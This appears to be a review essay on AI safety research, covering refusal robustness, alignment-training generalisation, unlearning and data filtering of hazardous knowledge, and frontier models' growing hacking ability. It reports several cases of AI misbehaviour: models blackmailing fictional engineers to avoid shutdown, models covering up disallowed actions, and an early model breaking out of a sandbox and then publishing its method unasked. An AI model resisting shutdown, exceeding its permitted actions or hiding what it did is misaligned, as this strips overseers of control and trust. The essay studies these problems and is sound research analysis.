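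The reasoning model apparently recognised the harm. When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the tasks might be harmful, the models gave a probability above 99%. The researchers hypothesise that training for complex planning damaged the model's existing refusals.

Their comparison can't isolate the cause. The two versions went through different post-training, and the researchers had no control over how much safety training each received or whether it included tasks with tools. Only one version writes out its reasoning, so the difference might come from reasoning during the task rather than from anything the model lost in training. Supplying the tools cut the gap from 47 points to 24, which suggests that planning accounts for part of it. GPT-5, which also reasons, refused 77.9% of the harmful tasks when it chose its own tools, so a model can have both reasoning ability and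 a high refusal rate. A better test would give two copies of one starting model the same safety training and train only one of them to reason.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to this design by holding the starting model fixed and changing the training method. In their tests, reasoning mostly strengthened refusals. In one set of attacks on the Llama model, 34.3% succeeded after plain imitation and 6.7% after imitation with reasoning. This result and the earlier one could both be right, because their training examples taught the model to reason about whether a request was harmful, while reasoning training usually teaches a model to solve harder problems.

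### When a safety score measures ability

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer that trains a more capable model will see its scores on these benchmarks improve even without any safety work, and could mistake the gain in ability for a gain in safety.

For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the opposite error is possible, since a weak model may avoid doing harm simply by failing. Ma and colleagues found that several models seemed to refuse more often on the longest harmful tasks than on the shortest. They attribute this to models that could not plan the task and failed in ways that looked like refusals. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) avoids this problem in tests of agents that operate phones by looking only at moments when the next action decides whether the outcome is safe. It records whether the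 agent acts safely, acts unsafely or does nothing useful. On this test, general skill with a phone did not reliably predict safe choices, so the pattern Ren and colleagues found doesn't extend to every kind of safety.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which an agent received deliberately inverted forecasts of what its actions would lead to. It scored 90.1 out of 100 for keeping to safety rules but completed only 13.7% of its tasks. In another condition, where the agent could see the real effects of an action in a sealed test environment, it scored 84.7 and completed 78.3%. Most developers would want the agent in the second condition, despite its lower safety score.

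Damage to a model can also make it look dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models so heavily on multiple-choice questions that the models answered harmful requests with a single letter. These answers were useless, but the automated judge labelled many of them unsafe.

Judges and benchmarks also give conflicting results for models that still work properly. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model scored as safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their models twice under matched conditions, it switched between answering and refusing on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Differences of a point or two between safety methods therefore deserve little weight unless they recur across several tests.

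### How far alignment training generalises

A good score may also apply only to situations that resemble the training. In earlier tests at Anthropic, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' harmlessness training, rather than to some other part of their training. Almost all of the harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools, and the models did not apply it to tasks in which they acted by themselves. Adding tools to those conversations, even tools that the model had no reason to use, reduced the misbehaviour. The same kind of gap could explain some of the difference between the two Qwen3 models.

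The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios with temptations similar to those in the tests, each paired with a response in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

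A very different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas of their own and Claude advised them, did as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the company's written statement of values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training on imitations of the test also made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The model trained on advice did better on both the test and an audit. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning, and that conduct kept improving during it. This is some of the best evidence that refusals and other safety behaviour can last through further training, but it comes from one company's models and training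 process.

A model's earlier training affects what it learns from alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good conduct. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. Safety examples that worked on one model may therefore produce a different result on another.

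In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported more success. Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, none of which degraded capabilities. The fixes improved scores on the benchmarks Claude was targeting. The experience with Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason to ask for separate audits before concluding that behaviour has improved more widely.

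In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account of the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. He added that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

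## 2024 onwards: removing a single dangerous capability

A model that doesn't know how to make a virus more infectious doesn't need to refuse to explain it, and an attacker who gets past its safety training gains little. From 2024, researchers tried to remove single dangerous abilities from trained models, or to stop models from learning them. Most of this work used biology as its test case.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

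Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model first need to measure it, preferably with a test they can publish without teaching anyone to build a weapon. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers. Experts wrote questions about knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, such as an early step towards it or one component of it, and discarded anything they judged sensitive.

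The 1,520 biology questions cover topics such as virology and the history of biological weapons. The 412 chemistry questions cover the steps from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. The 2,225 cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack. About two-thirds concern finding vulnerabilities and preparing to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage.

A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. TIME gave the example of GPT-4, which answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, although research at the time suggested that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did.

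### Training a model to forget

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, which they called CUT. They took a model's internal activity when a prompt described it as a novice in a subject, and subtracted its activity when the prompt described it as an expert. This gave them a direction in which to push. They then trained the model to minimise

forget + *α* × retain

where "forget" is how far the model's activity on hazardous text lies from its original activity plus that push, and "retain" is how far its activity on Wikipedia text has moved from the original. The number *α* sets how much weight the second term gets.

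They applied the method to the biology and cybersecurity knowledge of two open models. Someone guessing at random would score about 25% on every test in this table:

| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| | After unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | Original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
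| | After unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Three older methods removed less of the targeted knowledge from Zephyr and lowered its MMLU score by 5 to 17 points. CUT was evidently much more selective, but it greatly lowered Zephyr's scores in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the removed material. Because MMLU covers 57 subjects, a model can lose most of its introductory computer security knowledge while its average barely changes. That loss would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted the model to write secure software.

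Li and colleagues did not remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. TIME reported that they considered dangerous chemical knowledge more intertwined with general knowledge than dangerous biology or cyber knowledge, and thought it could enable less damage. They also acknowledged that much security knowledge is dual use, so removing it could harm defenders as much as attackers. They proposed giving the public the model with the knowledge removed, and giving approved users, such as security professionals, the original.

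Li and colleagues could not recover the targeted knowledge by training simple detectors on the models' internal activity, but said that their method would not stop people from reteaching it to a model with public weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that several hundred steps of further training or fewer could consistently undo the existing methods for making a model resist retraining. In their tests, even harmless training on Wikipedia articles rapidly undid the protection from circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.

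The likely explanation is that these methods change how a model uses its knowledge but leave most of it in the weights. Researchers are still refining unlearning, but often on old models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU, a later form of Li and colleagues' method. It tested two models, Zephyr-7B again and the even smaller Phi-1.5.

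### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping a model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They built a list of key terms from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored almost half of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

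The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, but showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology. When O'Brien and colleagues had the filtered models rate each possible answer to the hazardous biology questions without seeing the alternatives, the models did no better than chance.

They used this format partly because the original questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on WMDP biology. This also makes the earlier unlearning results harder to interpret. If a model that knew no biology could pick up such tricks and score well above 25%, a score of 29% after unlearning may mean that the training disrupted the model's responses to biology questions rather than turning it into a novice.

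The removal also lasted longer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text close to the removed material, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Training on Wikipedia did not restore the knowledge at all. Presumably this is because a filtered model has to learn the subject, whereas an unlearned model only has to regain access to it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

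Filtering gave much less protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then gave the models each question with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models did well on these. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when given the abstract, but no combination of defences held against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien later worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and wrote that it "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

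Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filtered model scored 30.8% on questions from WMDP, down from 33.7%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The experiment can't show much about removal when the unfiltered model was already so close to chance, but it found no significant drop in scores on code, prose and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

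They also found that a classifier could do well on a test and still be a poor filter. The classifier that scored best on a test of invented documents was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it only to double-check what a cheaper one had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering.

Filters can also act on individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for separating a dangerous subject from a harmless, closely related one. They blocked models from learning from medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical ability, this preserved more ability in biology than removing whole documents did.

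The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

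In the same experiment, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Some researchers had suggested that a model needs to know about harmful material to recognise and decline it, and earlier work on toxic language supported them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because toxicity is a tendency, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove.

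Outsiders can't tell how much the large developers filter dangerous knowledge from their training data. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open model it released in 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, who said that the leading companies could certainly do this kind of filtering but were "incredibly secretive". O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had disclosed exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

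### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering has two practical drawbacks. It produces only a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so a developer who also wants a full version for vetted users has to pay for a second training run. It also depends on labels, and cheap labels are inaccurate. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that to catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had to flag so many harmless ones that they made up 56% of what it flagged.

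Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed another approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training makes small changes to a model's weights after each piece of text. Gradient routing restricts which weights each text can change, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the network. The developer can then delete that part.

Shilov and colleagues, working in a research programme run by Anthropic, refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model that they trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, although the model needed 6% more computing power to reach the same general level. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as for the strictest filter, whereas a model that had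 unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. To a model with 800 million parameters, they added four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The virology module always learned from virology text, while the general weights learned from it only half the time. The developer can switch each module on or off after training, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

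Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, with little effect on general performance, and the removal survived a limited amount of further training about equally well. Roland and colleagues also tested an unlearning method, but its removal mostly did not survive further training. The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When they removed the labels from half of the training data, the new model with the relevant module off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through, because the unlabelled text had got past the filter.

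The researchers repeated the work at seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size. But in a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. An attacker cares about this absolute ability rather than the gap. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so. Nobody yet knows how post-training would affect the separation.

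### Whether the biology results carry over to cybersecurity

Filtering seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. Hacking relies partly on knowledge like this, such as the details of known vulnerabilities, and a filter could remove many of these. But a model can also find a new flaw by reading a program and working out how it handles unexpected input. It learns to do this from ordinary code, bug reports and fixes, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would also remove much of what teaches a model to program.

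The finding about information in the prompt is a bigger problem for cybersecurity than for biology, because someone looking for a flaw in a program usually starts by giving the model the program, while someone who wants a filtered model's help with a pathogen has to find the right papers first. The model can often look up the other information it needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, warns that online search can give a model abilities that its developer kept out of training.

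Experiments on unlearning cybersecurity knowledge have had mixed results. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop on WMDP's offensive cybersecurity questions, with little effect on general computing questions or MMLU. So developers can apparently separate some of this factual knowledge from general ability. But the outcome depends heavily on which texts the model is trained to forget. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that training a model to forget CTFTime, a collection of cybersecurity texts, caused a large drop in general ability. Texts that a language model wrote for the purpose worked about as well as those chosen by WMDP's experts.

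Results on code show that unlearning can easily damage abilities it isn't meant to remove. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods left models practically unusable for programming. Some refused to write code, and others wrote code with invalid syntax. *UNBIND* (2026) did far better. It reduced the reproduction of chosen pieces of code by 97% to 99%, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and six fewer on another. But it aimed to stop a model from repeating particular code, as a copyright holder might want, and a model that can't reproduce a known exploit may still be able to write a new one.

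The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built also leaves open whether a single dangerous capability can be removed on its own. They trained the module on security research papers and put code in mainstream languages into the general training data. Deleting the module therefore made the model worse at predicting security papers, but whatever the model had learned about security flaws from ordinary code stayed in the general weights. They also measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether it could use what it knew. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

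WMDP has a similar limitation. Some of its cybersecurity questions require a model to reason about code, and a few involve very simple exploits, but choosing among four answers is very different from breaking into a network. A test of whether cybersecurity capability had been removed would have to give the model real programs to attack, and none of these experiments did.

### Whether a model ignorant of flaws writes insecure code

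*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, proposed training models without information about known vulnerabilities, the techniques and tools for exploiting them, or the defences that attackers have to get round. It argued that this material is narrow and self-contained, and that most legitimate users don't need it. One objection raised in a discussion of the post was that filtering out security knowledge might leave programmers with worse software.

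A commenter replied that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, which hurried users would put on the internet without checking. Attackers could then take over the machines that ran it. A model that couldn't program at all would be safer in this respect, because it would not appear to have solved the user's problem.

The author convinced the commenter by arguing that writing secure code and attacking it require quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know about common flaws and how to avoid them, and the author agreed that this should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that write code. Programmers don't need to know how attackers defeat the protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically, or which flaws people found in particular products over the past few years.

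The reply is a good defence of the model's ability to write new code. But developers now also want models to review existing code, and a model needs the knowledge that the author would keep to find flaws in someone else's program. A filtered model would probably know less about turning a flaw into an attack but could still locate it. Defenders would also lose the model's help with writing exploits, which they often need to judge how serious a flaw is. The author suggested that professionals such as penetration testers could train narrow models of their own. A removable module would cost less, if it worked for this kind of skill.

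Another commenter worried that the proposal would distract from models clever enough to learn hacking from scratch. The author sympathised, but expected such models to arrive only after other dangers had appeared. The proposal also relied on models learning slowly from examples, so that a filter could miss some material without much harm. Later evidence counts against both assumptions. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even a small amount of harmful text can influence a large model, and Claude Opus 5 became better at hacking although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cyber tasks.

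### Capability control as a goal of its own

These difficulties are part of the background to Siddiqui and colleagues' February 2026 argument for treating capability control and alignment as separate goals. A developer can impose hard limits through the training data, the model's weights or the system around the model. Siddiqui and colleagues expect each method to fail in its own way. Data filters, for example, have to catch nearly all of the relevant text. They therefore want developers to use all three methods.

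One objection is that separate limits would be redundant because a perfectly aligned model would withhold dangerous help anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that attackers can fake the context, and that relying on post-training alone may damage performance more than spreading the work across data, weights and safeguards outside the model.

They also conjecture that most of the alignment tax comes from controlling capabilities and little from teaching a model to follow people's intentions. Their evidence is over-refusal, which they attribute to safety guardrails. This may be right about helpfulness, but the InstructGPT results count against it as a general claim. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work, and their model still lost up to 21 points on a reading test when it learned to follow instructions.

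For open models, Siddiqui and colleagues put most weight on controlling the training data, since users can undo every other control. For abilities that a model can assemble from harmless parts, they consider safeguards outside the model the best fit. Much of hacking is one of these abilities, because its parts include reading code, spotting mistakes and testing fixes, which developers are trying to improve. On this view, a coding model would keep most of its ability to hack, and its developer would have to rely on classifiers and on vetting users.

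## 2025 to April 2026: hacking ability grows with coding ability

Developers can add classifiers even when they don't know how dangerous a model is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for more dangerous models. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The policy requires these safeguards unless Anthropic can show that a model is sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before a model clearly required them.

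The precaution probably had little effect on ordinary users, because ASL-3 was narrow in scope. Its new classifiers blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially extended, multi-step help, which few people have legitimate reasons to request. More than 100 security controls protected the weights from theft. If later tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the protections.

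OpenAI could not change its mind in the same way about gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous the larger model could become if a skilled attacker with a budget of millions of dollars removed its refusals and trained it for biology or hacking. They compared their worst-case versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, they also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open models that anyone could already download.

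The worst-case versions of gpt-oss were weaker than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues did not prepare worst-case versions of the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which makes their comparison cautious. The absolute result is less certain, because their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and other researchers had got better results with more elaborate tools. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of small steps could reach a dangerous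 level without any one release looking like a big change.

They found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking for reasons that had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Because these weaknesses also make a model a poor programmer, developers were working hard to fix them.

### OpenAI's first High rating

In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden token. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI linked its recent gains particularly to models working for longer without help.

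OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so these figures don't show how often a single attempt works. If all the challenges were equally hard, a rise from 27% to 76% would mean that the success rate per attempt had gone from about 2.6% to 11%, which is still a fourfold improvement. An attacker who can retry without being noticed benefits from the higher success rate over multiple attempts.

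OpenAI said in December that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, but stayed below the threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or stay hidden.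 It chose a test for each skill and set a threshold on each.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, though its score on the capture-the-flag test only matched its predecessor's. The table gives the other two results and results from Irregular, an outside security lab.

| Tester | Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex (%) | GPT-5.3-Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Simulated network attacks | not fully tested | 53 | 80 |
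| OpenAI | Exploiting web applications | not given | 87 | 90 |
| Irregular | Network attacks | 100 | 68 | 86 |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80 | 75 | 72 |
| Irregular | Avoiding detection | 53 | 52 | 53 |

The evidence was far from conclusive. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, which OpenAI measured with the web application test. GPT-5.3-Codex's three-point lead on that test amounted to about three attempts in 102. The gain on network attacks was much larger, but a scenario counted as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did not beat the older, general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking in any category, although Irregular ran the older models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in another test of planning and running multi-stage attacks.

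OpenAI acknowledged most of this. It said that success on its three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because none of its simulated networks had the defences of a hardened target. It claimed only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

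Other companies' thresholds are no easier to apply. The Frontier Model Forum found that several depend on words such as "significant" or "material", so each developer must judge how much help for an attacker is too much.

OpenAI treated the model as High but still released it. Anyone with an account could use it, but people who often made risky security requests had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains. Because these restrictions were mild, OpenAI had little to lose by applying the High label on weak evidence.

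### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

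Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of the program). Claude Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

The researchers then looked for flaws that nobody had reported, since a model may remember known ones. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working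 ones the next morning.

Anthropic got the Firefox figure by testing the browser's JavaScript engine without some of the defences that surround it in normal use, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the researchers removed those two bugs. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

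Outside tests supported the claim of a large advance but found limits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control environment. Neither network had active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

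Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said that the changes that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. But "explicitly" could mean only that Anthropic did not train the model on exercises in writing exploits, and the company did not disclose how much security material the training data contained.

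### The decision to withhold it

Anthropic decided against general release because a widely available model could speed up attacks before defenders had fixed the flaws it could find. The company's own rules would have allowed the release. Anthropic wrote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it judged that catastrophic risks in the areas the policy covered remained low. The thresholds that developers had written since 2023 to govern such choices therefore did not determine this decision.

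The company instead gave access to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Classifiers monitored the partners' use but did not block it, because defenders needed abilities that Anthropic would have to restrict in a public version. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block clearly prohibited uses and most exploit development, and to test the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

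In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and over-refusal did not rise. The model's refusals had improved along with its capability, so poor refusals were not the reason for withholding it. But halving the share of harmful requests a model accepts can't make up for hacking ability that grew dozens of times over, as it did on the Firefox test.

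The evidence on the other part of safety behaviour, whether the model respected limits on its own actions, was less reassuring. A tester told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic had delayed widespread internal use of the model for a 24-hour review of its conduct, the first time it had done this for any model. But it admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it gave staff access. Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

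### Whether the danger was exaggerated

Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating, and outsiders could check very little at first. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, so Anthropic kept the rest secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let others confirm later that the company already had them. Professional reviewers paid by Anthropic had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

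*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, assessed the public evidence in June. It separated finding vulnerabilities from writing exploits, a distinction that resolves much of the disagreement. On an index of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months).

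The sceptics had a better case on finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a security startup, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of those flaws an older model would have found with the same money.

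Other critics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose public release had not caused a cyber catastrophe. Less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

The two models seemed tied partly because both scored near the maximum on old tests and because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 attempts and never completed the simulation. Harder tests of exploit writing showed a clearer difference between the two models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports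 that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases based on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. No other model gained full control in any of these cases under the same conditions.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a model for a small group of vetted companies. This suggests that the concern was not just publicity, although Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for building powerful models. The stronger objection is that withholding a model gains little time when competitors are close behind. Cheng and colleagues themselves expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Even a few months is useful to software makers with thousands of flaws to fix, if they can write and distribute the patches in time.

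### How closely hacking follows coding

Anthropic's explanation implies that a developer can't make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking. Mythos Preview improved at both. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026), a post on a security company's blog, reports that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But its score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad rose even more, from 42.3% to 97.6%. Because the model improved at nearly everything at once, nobody can tell how much of its hacking ability came from coding.

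Hacking and coding ability have also grown at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

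The match is less precise than it looks. AISI's estimate the previous November was eight months. Its test contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test could barely measure their ability. Two abilities that grow exponentially will also appear closely linked even if neither affects the other, because both could depend on larger models and more training.

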